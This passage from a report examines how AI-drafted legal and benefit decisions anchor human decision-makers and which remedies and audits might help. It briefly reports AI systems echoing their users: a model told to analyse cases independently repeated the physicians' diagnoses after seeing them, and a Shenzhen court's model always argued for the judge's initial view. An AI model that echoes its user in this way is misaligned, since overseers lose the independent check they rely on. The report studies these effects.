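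A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers and nine cases, measured judgments of the probability of guilt on a scale from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment gave an average of 18, and people who had already seen it gave an average of 28. When the statements pointed to guilt and the AI to innocence, the averages were 80 and 71. Again the advantage didn't last once both groups had seen the AI's assessment. At that point, 31% of the judge-first group and 30% of the other group correctly handled all three cases where the AI was wrong.

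Seeing a correct AI assessment before judging helped people in the first experiment. Of those who saw the AI's assessment first, 63% judged both of the cases where the AI was right correctly, compared with 35% of those who judged alone. In the larger experiment, Agudo and colleagues found no significant difference.

The design may have weakened the remedy, because on the last screen people had to confirm or modify the AI's assessment rather than their own. Someone who had judged the defendant innocent had to reject the AI's answer and enter her own again, with no written reasons to consult. The tribunal member would start from her own note, which might protect her first view better, but this experiment didn't test that.

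Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Who Goes First?* that earlier results on whether people should judge before or after seeing the AI's advice were also mixed. In a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, people who made a provisional prediction before seeing a risk score did slightly better overall. A similar experiment in 2021 found neither anchoring nor a difference in performance.

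### Making people wait or ask

Software can also hold back the AI's answer without asking for a first judgment. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several such designs, which psychologists call cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick thinking at the moment of decision. The 199 participants, recruited online in the United States, looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that contained less. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

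Some participants had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. Some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Comparison groups either saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately or worked without AI.

| | Right ingredient, AI wrong | Right ingredient, all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| AI answer shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
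| AI answer delayed or withheld | 27% | 57% |

The forcing designs undid a little less than half of the damage from wrong AI suggestions. Participants still followed those suggestions 48% of the time, down from 64%. The overall result barely changed, so participants must have done worse when the AI was right. Given that a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, their accuracy with correct suggestions would have fallen from about 72% to 67%.

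Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three forcing designs, so deciding first was not clearly better than waiting, but the experiment was small enough that it could have missed a moderate difference. People who wait may also form an answer in their heads. This could explain why a 30-second wait helped here when extra time did little in the experiments by Rastogi and colleagues, where the prediction was on the screen the whole time.

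Showing the AI's material in stages seems to be a poor substitute for deciding before reading it. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending with the help of an AI prediction, and some also read analyses written by a language model. The analyses did not significantly change accuracy or reliance on the AI, whether they appeared one after another or all at once. A court that wants a member to form her own judgment first should therefore probably lock the whole draft until she has saved her note.

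### Attachment to the first answer

A person's own first answer can also become an anchor. If the draft in Mrs Dekker's case were right and the member wrong, the member might stick to 65 because of her note.

The experiment by Fogliato and colleagues illustrates this danger. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output straight away, and eight saw it only after recording a provisional diagnosis. Those eight changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the output, which was about 5% of the answers on which they and the AI had disagreed.

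The radiologists should have changed more of their answers. Their final answers differed from the AI's on 11% of findings, and the AI was more accurate overall (94% against 90%). The AI was therefore right in roughly two thirds of the disagreements, assuming the majority view of the 10 to 13 other radiologists who had labelled each image was correct.

The eleven who saw the AI first had the opposite problem. On findings that radiologists normally agree about, they were right 96% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 94% for those who decided first. When the AI was wrong, they were right 62% of the time, compared with 66%. With so few participants, these differences are uncertain, but they fit the pattern in the meals experiment.

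The study also contains an unusually clean measure of anchoring. The software marked a finding with a red flag once the AI's confidence reached 60%. A finding at 61% is hardly more likely to be real than one at 59%, so the flag adds almost no information to the percentage beside it. Yet at that threshold, the chance of reporting a finding jumped by 24 percentage points for radiologists who saw the output straight away, compared with 11 points for those who decided first. The radiologists who decided first changed almost none of their answers after seeing the flags, so most of their 11-point jump must reflect chance or differences between the findings. Subtracting it from the 24-point jump leaves about 13 points attributable to the flag.

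Anchoring was weak on findings that needed immediate care. When the AI flagged one of these, 67% of the AI-first answers and 65% of the others reported it. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists put more effort into the urgent findings. A tribunal member might likewise be less anchored by a draft on the main issue than on a side issue, such as the date from which a benefit is due.

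Deciding first also seemed to make the radiologists feel finished with a case. When they saw a finding the AI hadn't flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% in the other group.

Doctors in a more recent trial were much more willing to revise their answers. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American physicians difficult diagnostic cases and a version of GPT-4 adapted for the task. The 43 physicians who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after consulting the AI. The 27 who could use it from the start scored 85%, but chance could explain the difference between 82% and 85%.

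On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, so deciding first may have lowered scores. Among the physicians who answered first, scores on these parts rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12. But the AI alone did at least as well as the physicians who used it. Bad advice was therefore fairly rare, and the trial provides little evidence on whether deciding first protects against a wrong draft.

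Pathologists also revised their answers. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the experts first estimated alone, then moved about halfway towards the AI's figure.

The results may differ partly because of what happened after people gave their first answer. The physicians' system compared its analysis with theirs, listed the points of disagreement and criticised both analyses. The physicians then had to keep or revise their answers. The radiologists had to reopen a form they had just completed. The two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation, but they give some support to listing the disagreements before making a final decision.

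The physicians' trial also shows why the AI shouldn't see the person's first judgment. The AI had instructions to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. But in a sample of cases where it had received those answers, its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% for the same cases when it had not seen any answers. A member who types in 65 and then asks for an independent draft may get one that repeats her own opinion.

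### Lost time and token answers

Deciding first took little extra time in these experiments. Both groups of radiologists averaged just over three minutes per image. The physicians who answered first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions, the gap grew to a statistically significant 92 seconds.

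Deciding before reading the AI's draft takes more time with legal files, because reading them is so much of the work. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied debt cases in Los Angeles in which the defendant never responded. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes checking each case against more than a dozen requirements, and the files average about 55 pages. In an experiment with 66 law students, those with an AI assistant reviewed each requirement 25.9% faster and were 6.0% more accurate. A reviewer who did the whole check unaided before reading the AI's recommendations would lose all of that time saving. The court handles up to 30,000 such requests a year, so one extra minute per case would add up to 500 hours of work a year.

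This objection is weaker where the decision-maker has to read the file anyway. The member in Mrs Dekker's case must read it to hold a proper hearing, and writing a two-line note adds only a minute or two. If the draft then reaches the same outcome for the same reasons, the member still saves the time it takes to write the decision.

Users may dislike the procedure even when it takes no extra time. The radiologists who decided first called the AI useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group. They rated its help with speed at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, while the other group rated it at 4.2. In the experiment with the meals, the more people trusted and liked the system, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and harm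 performance. The physicians were happier, and about 95% in each group said they would use the tool in their daily work, but they had volunteered for a study of AI.

A busy officer can also fake the first judgment. Suppose she has forty appeals waiting and knows that most fail. She types "refuse, no good cause" for Mr Yilmaz without opening his file, sees that the draft also refuses, and signs. The procedure has made things worse, because the agency now has a record of an independent judgment she never made.

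Even in the physicians' trial, where participants were paid and a researcher was on hand, 6 of the 43 who had to answer first did not always follow the instructions. Some pasted in the case without their own answers. Requiring reasons with page numbers makes a token answer harder to produce. A supervisor can also look for notes saved within a minute of opening a long file, though an officer who copies a page number from the index would still go undetected.

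The people most inclined to skip the procedure may also benefit least from it. Buçinca and colleagues asked participants how much they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy it more, but only from 3% to 6% among the others. Both groups gained about equally on the easier part of the task, picking out the right ingredient.

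### Every case, a sample or contested cases

An agency doesn't have to use the procedure on every appeal. The invented agency described earlier has 1,000 appeals, and the draft is wrong in 100 of them. Suppose that deciding first adds 20 minutes per case and raises the officers' accuracy from 40% to 60% when the draft is wrong. Suppose also that it lowers their accuracy from 97% to 95% when the draft is right, because some officers stick to their own mistakes.

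| Cases in which officers decide first | Extra hours | Gained where the draft is wrong | Lost where the draft is right | Net gain in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 333 | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| A random 100 | 33 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 200 flagged cases, including 60 wrong drafts | 67 | 12 | 3 | 9 |

With these numbers, the targeted version does more good than full use and takes a fifth of the effort. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026), a theoretical study, reaches a similar result. In its model, working independently only on flagged cases can work better than doing so on all of them, provided that flagging takes no effort and the flag arrives before the person starts. A warning that a draft is doubtful therefore has to reach the officer before they read it.

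Choosing which cases to flag for this procedure is difficult. Limiting it to contested cases would miss many of the people most at risk from a wrong draft, because they often contest very little. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment without a response, all of which a rule for contested cases would have excluded. In 4% of them, a major defect should have prevented the judgment, and in 10% the amount should have been lower (the two groups may overlap).

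The uncertainty the drafting system reports isn't a reliable flag either, since it can't reflect a page the system overlooked. Facts about the file may work better, such as evidence that arrived after the agency's original decision.

Having officers decide first in a random sample of cases changes few outcomes, but it lets the agency measure how reading the draft first affects decisions. For example, the software could lock the draft in a random tenth of cases until the officer has saved her note. If officers follow 95% of the drafts they read before deciding and 88% of those they read afterward, the seven-point difference is due to the order of work, apart from chance and any extra care officers take when they know a case is in the sample. Sampling also keeps officers in practice at judging cases themselves. In the theoretical model, deciding first helps people who have learned by working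 independently, but people who have learned by following the AI do slightly worse than if they had seen its answer first.

For a high-volume agency, the best place to start seems to be deciding first in a random sample of cases and in flagged cases. A tribunal member who reads the whole file and holds a hearing would lose much less by deciding first in every case. Either could also adopt Agudo and colleagues' suggestion to let a third person settle the cases where the human and the AI disagree. If they disagreed in 26% of cases, as in the earlier example, few agencies could afford to do this across their whole caseload.

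### Drafting after the decision

The member may also ask for a draft only after she has settled on 65, as Judge Rodriguez sometimes does. That protects her decision from the draft's influence, but the draft no longer works as a check, because a system told to justify 65 will probably produce support for it rather than point out mistakes. To get both a second opinion and help with the writing, she would need two drafts, one written without her answer and one based on it.

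A decision-maker who settles the outcome before reading the AI draft still exposes her reasons to its influence. For *Interacting with AI at Work*, Solovey, Flanagan and Chen (2025) held focus groups with 12 British judges, five from the UK Supreme Court. The judges generally regarded both the decision and its written form as human work, though the groups also discussed AI help with first drafts in high-volume courts. In *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, a later chapter on the same discussions, one judge describes thinking the result through as a critical part of writing the difficult passages of a judgment.

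If that is right, a fluent AI draft written after the decision can still affect the outcome, because the member no longer has to explain the decision in her own words. If she tried to explain why Mrs Dekker's incapacity is 65% and not 50%, she might find that her reasons support only 55%. The evidence for this is the opinion of a few judges, most of them from senior courts where judges write every word themselves, and it may apply less to an officer who fills in standard paragraphs.

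The note from the second step offers some protection. The member can give the system her two or three reasons, ask it to write those out, and compare the text with her note before she signs. The draft might say that Mrs Dekker gave a consistent account at the hearing, simply because decisions in favour of an appellant often include such a sentence. The member has to check whether she actually found that, and delete the sentence if she didn't. Otherwise a higher court may uphold or overturn her decision because of a finding she never made.

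## Changing the draft, the warning and the review

Officers who read the AI draft before the file have no independent judgment to protect them from anchoring. Their agency can still change what the draft contains, what warning comes with it and how signed decisions are reviewed. Researchers have tested few of these measures on people with legal training, and none of the tests below had judges decide cases from full drafts.

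### Leaving the outcome blank

A draft in Mrs Dekker's case could set out the evidence, the rules and the comparable rulings but leave an empty box in place of the 45%. The member would still get much of the help without seeing the number. She would also have to write the conclusion herself whatever she decided, so agreeing with the system would no longer be the quickest way to finish.

The best support for this is Albright's finding that recommendations influenced Kentucky's bail judges independently of the risk predictions. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* explains the finding for general readers. But Albright's research didn't involve removing an outcome from a written draft, so for drafts the blank box is only a proposal.

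Readers may also be able to infer what the box is meant to hide. If the member reads that there is no specialist evidence on sitting and then sees five rulings between 40% and 50%, they can work out the missing number. An agency could check for this by showing the draft, with the outcome left blank, to some colleagues who haven't seen the file and asking them to guess the outcome. If nine out of ten guess "refuse" for Mr Yilmaz, the draft still effectively proposes a refusal. In a clear case, colleagues may agree only because the facts point to one outcome, so the check is most useful where officers tend to disagree.

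### Reasons against the draft

The agency could also keep the 45% and ask the member why it might be wrong. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested this consider-the-opposite technique on 60 German car mechanics and dealers. The experimenter brought a ten-year-old Opel to their workplace and asked whether a dent was worth repairing. He mentioned to some that he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 marks, and to others that it should sell for about 5,000. An independent expert had valued it at 3,300 marks for a sale to a dealer and 4,500 for a purchase from one.

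Half of the experts had to list arguments against the experimenter's figure before giving their own. This reduced the anchoring effect, even though all the experts had the car in front of them and more than five years' experience.

Mussweiler and colleagues also describe an experiment by Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson on the chance that a Republican would win the next US presidential election. Participants first compared that chance with the last two digits of their social security number. Anchoring was significant among those who then gave a reason in favour of what the number implied and among those who gave no reason, but not among those who gave a reason against it.

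That difference matters for courts, because a judge normally writes reasons for the outcome she has chosen. If the draft has pulled her towards 55%, explaining that figure only brings more supporting facts to mind. This may be why asking judges to explain their awards didn't help in the experiment with the court TV show.

Politeness could explain part of the result with the cars. A mechanic may not want to tell a possible customer that a car is worth far less than its owner thinks, and a request for counterarguments gives the mechanic permission to say so. Mussweiler and colleagues anticipated this objection and reasoned that, if the counterarguments themselves reduced anchoring, experts who thought of more of them should show less of it. Politeness is a smaller concern with software, though an officer may still feel awkward about contradicting her own agency.

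In a second study, the effects of the anchor and the counterarguments were additive. Listing counterarguments seems to act as a separate push in the opposite direction, so it can also push people away from a good draft. Suppose the draft pulls the member's estimate from 65% to 55%, and listing counterarguments moves it back up to 61%. That move makes her estimate six points more accurate if the right answer was 65%, but six points less accurate if it was 45%.

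An agency could try this by having the software prompt the decision-maker, before each signature, for two reasons the proposed outcome might be wrong, with page numbers. General training in the technique might not be enough, since the car experts answered a direct question about a particular price. None of these participants were judges or lawyers deciding cases.

### A draft for each side

The system could also write the counterarguments by producing the best possible draft for each outcome. The officer deciding Mr Yilmaz's appeal would receive both the draft refusal and a draft that allows the appeal. To write the draft allowing it, the system would have to look for evidence that helps him, so it would be much more likely to use the phone call on page 14 and the hospital letter on page 37.

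One-sided text is especially risky for a judge who already leans towards its conclusion. *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, by Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, cites research by John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li on a court in Shenzhen, where judges decided first and then had a language model justify the result. The generated arguments always supported the judge's initial decision, so Liu and Li warn that judges can easily overlook errors in them. A judge would probably read an opposing draft more critically, and that draft might point out what is wrong with the first one.

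Brandon Waldon and co-authors recommend asking a model for the strongest arguments on both sides. Nielsen and colleagues think anchoring would remain a problem, at least when judges do this in an ordinary chat window. Neither view is based on an experiment with judges, so opposing drafts are also only a proposal.

In Mrs Dekker's case, one draft might argue for 35% and the other for 80%. The member could settle near the middle, at about 57%, because that feels fair. But the middle depends on how far apart the drafts are, and her lawyer could raise it by asking for 90%. In Mr Yilmaz's case there is no middle, but two equally fluent drafts can make a clear appeal look like a close one. The officer also has twice as much to read, and an officer with forty appeals waiting may read only the first one.

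Nielsen and colleagues prefer software that puts several answers side by side and highlights where they differ. Their main example is Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge who asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. By the time he published the answers in a 2024 concurring opinion, Google had replaced one of the chatbots, Bard, with Gemini. When Nielsen and colleagues put his questions to Google's newer models, both the wording of the answers and the way they leaned changed.

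A member who sees ten runs of the system, with figures from 35% to 60%, would at least know that 45% was one of several possible answers. But if all ten drafts omit what is on page 212, their agreement could make her more confident in the mistake. Nielsen and colleagues warn against treating consistency as proof that an answer is correct.

### Open issues and links to the file

A draft can list what the officer still has to decide instead of arguing for an outcome. For Mr Yilmaz, the list might include whether he knew about the second appointment, with a reference to pages 52 and 55. The officer would answer the questions, but the system would still choose them. In Judge Schlegel's case, a list that left out mootness would have been no better than the memo.

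*AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, another version of the study of debt cases by Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, provides some indirect evidence for such lists. In a random sample of 100 requests for judgment, the court had rejected none on the requirements the researchers checked, although six had major defects. Law students working with an explicit checklist but no AI rejected 79% of the cases with such defects. The checklist may have helped, but the students also had up to ten minutes per case, far more than court staff.

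The AI assistant in the same study linked its findings to the file. For each requirement, it retrieved the most relevant pages and copied the quotes and tables it needed. The software then searched for each passage in the original documents and discarded any it couldn't find. The model wrote its recommendation only from the remaining passages, and reviewers could open each one on its original page.

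With this assistant, the students made 53% fewer errors on the balance of the debt and 47% fewer on the date of the last payment. Both tasks involve searching many pages for one fact. But no group saw the recommendations without the links, so the study can't show how much the links contributed.

Worledge and colleagues also did not report how often students accepted a wrong recommendation. For the last payment date, the assistant was right in 86% of 217 reviews, so it was wrong in about 30. The students using it were right in 88%, so they made about 26 errors. They must have corrected at least four of the assistant's mistakes, but they could have corrected all 30 and made 26 mistakes of their own by rejecting good advice. They could therefore have caught anywhere from about 13% to 100% of the wrong recommendations.

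Links work well for catching invented quotes but poorly for catching omissions, because a sentence like "There is no specialist evidence on how long she can sit" has no page to link to. A draft could instead state which pages the system searched, for which terms, and which scans it couldn't read. The member might then learn that page 212 was a blurred fax. This too is only a proposal.

Software can also keep the source visible by highlighting the important parts of a document without hiding the rest. Nielsen and colleagues report that one such tool helped general readers answer comprehension questions faster and more accurately. The law students in the earlier highlighting experiment also worked faster, but neither result shows what happens when the software highlights the wrong passages.

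### When explanations make wrong advice more convincing

An explanation can make people accept a wrong recommendation more often. Worledge and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and others as evidence that this happens with explanations that show which parts of the input influenced an AI's answer. Such an explanation may make the answer seem well founded by describing how the system reached it, but it does little to help the reader check whether the answer is right. The online-fraud experiment found a similar increase in acceptance, although the advice there may have been correct.

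Later research cited by Worledge and colleagues suggests that explanations help when people can use them to verify the answer. Three explanations for refusing Mr Yilmaz's appeal show the difference:

- "This case resembles 180 earlier refusals." The officer can't check this against his file at all.
- "There is no evidence of good cause for either absence." She can check this, but only by reading all 84 pages, which is the work the draft was supposed to save.
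- "The agency posted the second invitation on 11 March (p. 55)." She can check this in seconds, and the page also shows the old address.

The first two are the most likely to increase acceptance of a wrong draft, because they sound like reasons and are slow or impossible to check. The third is better, but like the earlier draft's remark about 18 March, it can be accurate and still distract her from what matters on the page.

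The reader's incentives and the difficulty of the task also affect whether explanations help, so a format that works for law students in a quiet room may fail in a busy office. An agency should test its explanations on wrong drafts in particular, because on correct drafts a merely convincing explanation produces the same result as a useful one.

### Showing uncertainty

The system could propose "45%, plausible range 35 to 65%" instead of a single figure. The experiment in which online workers predicted students' results offers weak support for this. In Mrs Dekker's case, a wide range might reassure the member that her own 65% is defensible, though she could still anchor on the centre of the range.

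A specific doubt is probably more useful than a general one. A member who reads "The system could not read page 212" knows what to do next, which they wouldn't know from "Confidence: medium".

A system can also withhold advice that is unlikely to benefit the user. Noti and Chen (2022) designed one that tries to do this in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* and tested it in a large experiment, though not with judges reading drafts. In a court, the system could withhold its draft in types of cases where past drafts were often wrong, and the member would start from the file. Identifying those types of cases would require good records of past errors.

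### The Loomis warning

The best-known legal warning about AI advice comes from *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court decision on risk scores in sentencing. The court allowed judges to use the scores as long as no score alone determined a sentence and judges received written warnings about the tool's shortcomings. One warning is that studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as high-risk. *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016), a notice from the privacy organisation EPIC, reports the law professor Danielle Citron's objection that people tend to rely on automated decisions even when they suspect a malfunction.

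Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested the warnings on 878 laypeople in the United States with jury experience. They used fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. Participants saw a machine prediction, estimated the risk and decided whether to grant bail.

The warnings changed participants' risk estimates and confidence, but not their bail decisions. They also did not make participants better at identifying the defendants who reoffended. Max Planck Law's summary of the experiment, *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, reports that rewriting the warnings in plain language and adding that such predictions are often wrong made essentially no difference.

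A yes-or-no decision may hide part of a warning's effect. Suppose a participant refuses bail whenever she thinks the risk is above 50%. If a warning lowers her estimate from 70% to 60%, she still refuses. In Mrs Dekker's case, a ten-point change in the member's judgment would change the benefit decision itself, so warnings might matter more there. But they wouldn't necessarily improve the decision, since the participants' estimates changed without becoming more accurate.

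Engel and Grgić-Hlača then tried stronger measures. Feedback and payment for correct answers had a small effect that could be due to chance. When the researchers also added strong graphical warnings, participants followed the advice significantly less often, but they resisted it more when it was closer to the truth.

An invented example shows how this can do harm. Of 100 predictions that contradict a judge's first view, 70 are right and 30 are wrong. Before the warning, she follows 50 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones, so she decides 60 cases correctly. After the warning, she follows 38 of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones. She trusts the machine less, as the court intended, but now decides 50 cases correctly.

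The participants were laypeople deciding bail, while *Loomis* concerned judges and sentencing, so the result may not carry over exactly. But it fits older research on anchoring. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack report in *Anchoring effect* that telling people about the bias and its direction didn't reduce it, and neither did offering a prize for the best estimate. In another study, an anchor still had an effect a week later, so putting the draft aside for a few days may not help much either.

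General warnings about a system's limits therefore look like a weak remedy. A warning about the case at hand, such as "This draft does not mention the letter on page 212", is really a correction, and these experiments didn't test that kind of warning.

### Labels

A label that says "written by AI" is a minimal warning. Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024), in *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, tested its effect on 33 lawyers and 42 law students, most or all of them recruited through a Czech university and social media. Each participant read two one-page documents, one brief and one more detailed, in which a tenant acknowledged a debt. People had written both documents, but one was labelled "AI-generated" and the other "human-crafted", with the labels swapped for about half of the participants.

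Participants rated correctness from 1 to 5. Compared with the human label, the AI label lowered each document's score by about half a point, from 4.5 to 4.0 for the brief document and from 4.87 to 4.44 for the detailed one. Lawyers seemed to react less strongly to the label than students, but that difference could be due to chance.

Both documents met the legal requirements, so the AI label made participants harsher towards correct texts. This may reassure anyone worried that lawyers will trust AI drafts blindly, but the label would help a tribunal only if it also made readers better at finding errors, and neither document contained a deliberate error to find. Harasta and colleagues worry about a judge who rejects a valid claim because she knows a machine wrote the complaint.

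Without such a label, readers may even prefer the machine's text. Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues (2025), in *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers*, found that laypeople were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than on advice from lawyers. A label might reduce that preference somewhat, but it probably wouldn't weaken an anchor, since the junior lawyers who rolled dice were influenced by a number that most of them considered irrelevant.

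Labelling is still worthwhile, because a member who thinks a colleague wrote the draft can't judge how far to rely on it.

### What the EU AI Act asks

The EU's AI Act classes many legal AI systems as high-risk. These include systems that help judicial authorities establish facts, interpret the law or apply it to a case (Gültekin-Várkonyi, 2025, *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems*). The Act also lists systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, which would probably include the system that produced the draft in Mr Yilmaz's appeal. Most duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027.

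Article 14 of the Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias.

Awareness is a modest goal, since explicit warnings didn't change participants' decisions in the *Loomis* experiment. Article 14 doesn't specify how many wrong outputs a reviewer has to catch or mention anchoring, so a system could have excellent tools for finding errors and still pull every award towards its own figure. Training might do more than a warning screen. In the JudgeGPT trial, it changed how judges used the tool, though nobody measured how many wrong answers they accepted.

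Some drafting systems may be exempt from these duties under Article 6(3). A listed system isn't high-risk if it performs one of a few limited tasks and poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. These tasks include doing preparatory work for an assessment that a person will make and improving the result of work that a person has already completed.

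An index of Mrs Dekker's 310 pages and software that corrects the grammar of a finished ruling would both be good candidates for the exemption. A draft decision is a weak candidate, although a supplier could argue that it is preparatory too because the member still has to decide. A draft that proposes 45% already contains the assessment it is supposed to prepare, and the research on anchors gives good reason to expect that it will influence the outcome. A summary is harder to classify because it proposes nothing but can leave out page 212.

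The exemption also doesn't apply to systems that profile people. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects such as someone's health or performance at work. A system that works out Mrs Dekker's capacity for work from her medical records comes close to that definition, regardless of what its supplier calls the text it produces.

### California's rules

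California's courts have separate rules on generative AI for judges and staff. Standard 10.80 of the state's Standards of Judicial Administration covers judges who use it in their adjudicative role. Its repeated "should" indicates that it is advice. Judges should take reasonable steps to verify that the material is accurate, including material others prepared for them, and to correct errors and invented content. They should also consider whether to disclose their use of AI in content for the public.

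Rule 10.430 of the California Rules of Court is binding and requires any court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy on its use. The policy must cover staff use for any purpose and judges' use for tasks outside their adjudicative role. It must also require users to take reasonable steps to check and correct the output. A law clerk who has AI draft a ruling is therefore subject to a mandatory policy, while only the standard applies to the judge who decides the case.

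Both texts address false content, which makes them rules against automation bias. Neither includes an instruction to read the file before the draft or to consider the opposite outcome. A judge who checks every sentence and citation has probably complied with both, even if the draft moved her award by ten points.

### Withholding drafts at random

A court can measure whether its review works, starting by giving officers no draft in a random share of cases, say one in ten. Officers complete these cases without a draft, rather than seeing one after they record a first judgment. If officers allow 30% of appeals without a draft and 24% with one, the drafts have probably made them stricter.

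The comparison needs a large number of appeals. With 2,000 appeals, 200 of them without a draft, the margin of error around that six-point difference is between six and seven points, so the difference could be due to chance. With 10,000 appeals, the margin falls to about three points. A small tribunal would have to run the comparison for years or pool its results with others. Some officers should also work without drafts throughout, as Raji and Liu propose for risk scores.

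The comparison shows that the drafts changed decisions, but not whether the decisions got better or worse. To find out, experienced reviewers would have to reassess a sample of files without knowing which officers had received a draft.

### Planting errors in test files

The court can find out which errors officers miss by giving them closed or invented cases with known errors in the drafts. It should keep these test files separate from live appeals, so that no planted error ends up in a real decision. Officers should know that such tests take place, but not which drafts contain errors.

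The test drafts should contain different kinds of errors. Suppose twenty officers each review eight drafts, four of them correct and four with one planted error each. They catch 18 of 20 invented rulings and 14 of 20 false statements about the file, but only 6 of 20 missing pages and 5 of 20 drafts that answer the wrong question. The overall catch rate is 43 out of 80, or 54%, but the breakdown is more useful to the court because it shows that officers check what is in the draft and rarely notice omissions.

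The correct drafts are just as necessary, because an officer who rejects every draft would catch all the errors. The *Loomis* experiment shows that a stronger warning can produce this kind of indiscriminate distrust.

The court also needs a reliable answer key. Worledge and colleagues had three law students independently assess each of 200 debt cases, at about 14 minutes per case, and took the majority answer for each requirement. The students agreed on every sworn declaration but on only 85% of the questions about the last payment date. A panel will disagree more often about a degree of incapacity than the students did about a date. In incapacity cases, the court should therefore plant errors that don't depend on judgment, such as a letter that the draft ignores.

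### Wrong drafts and override rates

Test files show what officers can do when they know they might be tested. To learn what they do in ordinary work, the court has to search its signed decisions for wrong drafts, because the ones found without a search are a misleading sample.

Suppose reviewers reassess a random sample of 300 signed decisions and find that 30 of the drafts were wrong. The officers had corrected 12 of these and signed the other 18, or 60%, without correcting them. Claimants had appealed only two of those 18 decisions. A court that looked only at corrections and appeals would have known of 14 wrong drafts and believed that its officers had caught 12 of them, or 86%.

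Many agencies will be tempted to report how often officers override the system, because software can count that automatically. The table shows three invented offices, each with 1,000 appeals that can only succeed or fail.

| Office | Wrong drafts overridden | Right drafts overridden | Override rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 100 | 10 of 900 | 10% | 980 |
| B | 10 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 10% | 820 |
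| C | 27 of 30 | 3 of 970 | 3% | 994 |

Offices A and B have the same override rate, but B's officers override at random and would get better results by signing every draft. Office C has the lowest rate and the best results because its drafts are better. An agency that set a 10% override target would push C's officers to change decisions that were already right.

Real overrides can also be wrong. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), cited by Nielsen and colleagues, found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that only about 10% of judges outperformed a risk-prediction tool.

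Overall accuracy can hide changes too. When the law students checked whether the amount requested matched the complaint, they were right about 90% of the time with or without the AI assistant. But those with the assistant caught 18 of the 19 real defects, compared with 11 for those without it, and wrongly rejected about six more valid requests. Catching more defects is a large improvement for a defendant who would otherwise have paid too much. A court can see this improvement only if it counts missed errors and false alarms separately.
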